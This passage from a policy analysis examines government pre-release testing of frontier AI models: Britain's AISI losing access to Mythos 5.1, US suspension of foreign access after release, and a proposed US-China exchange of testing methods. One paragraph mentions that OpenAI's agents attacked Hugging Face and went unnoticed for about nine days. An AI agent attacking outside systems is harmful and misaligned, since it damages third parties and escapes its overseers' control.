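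The official's account is consistent with AISI's early access to Astra if American agencies tested that model first and AISI second, both before its public release. In that case, the policy would delay Britain's access, but not necessarily until after release. AISI was worse off with Mythos 5.1 because that model was not meant for the public, and AISI had no access while it was limited to American partners.

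Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the White House request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. It is uncertain how much AISI missed, as British ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely, and Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI has said it did not get.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it was unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1, which was by then 41 days old. He also did not say whether American agencies would still test models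 first.

Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

Voluntary access has a serious weakness as a model for a treaty, because a government can lose it without anyone breaking an agreement. Britain, a close ally of the United States with an experienced testing institute, lost access to at least one important model this way. It could tolerate the gap because it was not relying on AISI to check that the United States was obeying a limit. A rival that did rely on such tests would have to treat even a few weeks' interruption as a possible sign of cheating.

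### Access withdrawn from foreigners after release

The US government has also cut off foreigners' access to a model after its release. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter, which RUSI quotes, covered even the company's own foreign employees and made no exception for allied officials.

The government may have wanted to stop foreign competitors from collecting more of the model's answers, but it cannot have been protecting the model's secrecy, because anyone could already buy access to it. Whatever the reason, evaluators who agree to wait for release would need an exemption from export controls, written in advance, that a government would respect even during a security scare.

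This risk applies mainly to models that developers sell as a service. The United States could keep testing the Chinese open models it has downloaded even if China later decided to restrict access to them. RUSI expects American restrictions to encourage other countries to rely on open models, many of which are Chinese. If so, the US government may give foreign customers a reason to choose a competitor each time it suspends a service to protect its lead.

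### What the United States and China agreed to exchange

The US and China have promised each other much less than Britain or the US agencies receive. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

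On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two countries expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they would also discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) gives the same account of the speech, which the Treasury released that day.

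Under this plan, American and Chinese officials would each explain how they test their own country's models. Neither side would use the other's models or see its test results. The exchange could satisfy a duty to discuss testing, but it could not show that either side had tested its models.

Sharing test methods could still help governments prepare for a limit. DeepSeek and CAISI reached very different conclusions about V4 Pro because they used different tests, and a treaty that set a limit without agreed tests would invite the same dispute about every important model. Describing a method also reveals far less than showing a model, though it carries some risk. A rival that knows which attacks a government tests for can guess which ones it overlooks, and exact questions could help a developer train a model to pass. The governments could avoid the second problem by sharing the design of a test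 and keeping the questions secret.

The incident channel is meant to let each government alert the other quickly when one of its models causes serious trouble, but a government cannot send a warning until the model's owner discovers what happened. In July, OpenAI took about nine days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest American government could not have sent a useful warning before then. The channel also would not reveal a model that had caused no incident, or one whose owner kept quiet.

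Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

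Bessent did not mention access to models in his account of the meeting. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the business summit, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position would be hard to reconcile with giving foreign officials a right to test unreleased American models.

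### Security or commercial advantage

A government might refuse early access because it wants to repair its own computer systems before foreigners can use the model to attack them, or because it wants to protect its companies' lead. The distinction matters for a treaty because the first reason no longer applies once the repairs are finished, possibly well before release, while the second lasts at least until the model is public. The comparison below is an inference, since the US government has not explained its decisions in these terms.

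| Decision | If the aim was to repair American systems first | If the aim was to protect a commercial lead |
|---|---|---|
| Britain had to wait until US agencies had tested new models | Fits well, and is the reason officials gave | Fits poorly, because Britain has no major AI developer |
| Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American partners but to nobody abroad | Fits well if the partners protect important systems | Fits only if foreign partners were more likely to leak |
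| The US suspended foreign access to Fable 5 after release | Fits the stated worry about a way around the safeguards | Fits only as a way to limit copying |
| The US offered China testing methods but no models | Fits | Fits |

Britain's treatment is the most informative, because Britain had no sizeable competitor to which AISI could have passed Anthropic's secrets. According to RUSI, a group of companies including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems plans to build a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, but the group had only just announced the project in June. A leak from AISI to a third country is also possible. Neither worry seems strong enough to explain why the White House would delay its closest testing partner.

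The executive order also fits the defensive explanation, since much of it concerns repairing vulnerable software. It directs officials to give hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate the fixes. But the order is also meant to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

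We can estimate how long a purely defensive delay needs to be. Let *d* be the number of days that defenders need with a model to find and repair a flaw, and *e* the number of days a foreign team needs to find and exploit the same flaw. If the foreign team starts *w* days after the defenders, the repair is ready in time when:

*w* ≥ *d* − *e*

In the earlier example, defenders needed 20 days and attackers 10, so a delay of 10 days would be enough. The order's 30 days would protect systems that take up to 40 days to repair. If repairs took 90 days, the foreign team would have to wait 80. A defensive delay could then last as long as a commercial one, so outsiders could not tell the two apart by length.

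The delay also harms allies, who need time to repair their own systems. Narayan said that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. While Britain waits for a better model, its defenders cannot use it to look for flaws. American repairs to widely used software would also help British users, but nobody in Washington will fix flaws in systems that only the British government uses.

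With China, the two motives are much harder to separate. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he argued that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, anything that reduces the lead also weakens national security, so the security argument would still apply after the repairs were finished.

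Negotiators could learn which reason for refusing matters more by proposing a form of access that removes one of them. If China asked only for a single pass-or-fail test inside a sealed computer and the US government still refused, its concern would have to be something other than foreign use of the model, such as revealing the model's capabilities or trusting the hardware. A request to test a model that was good at AI research but poor at hacking would also help, because a delay would give defenders little benefit.

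If defence is the main concern, a treaty could let the owner's agencies test a model first and the rival's evaluators second, with both finishing before public release. The developer would have to wait 52 days after handing the model to its own government if the agencies took the full 30 days and the foreign evaluators then took 22, which is how long CAISI took to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2. A wait that long would be a heavy burden for a company like OpenAI, which replaced the first Astra after only 75 days. Testing at the same time could shorten the wait to 30 days, but the owner's defenders would lose their head start.

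By the earlier estimates, 22 days of supervised access would shorten the rival's lag behind the owner's models by one to six days. The developers might therefore object more to the delay in their own releases than to what the foreign evaluators learned.
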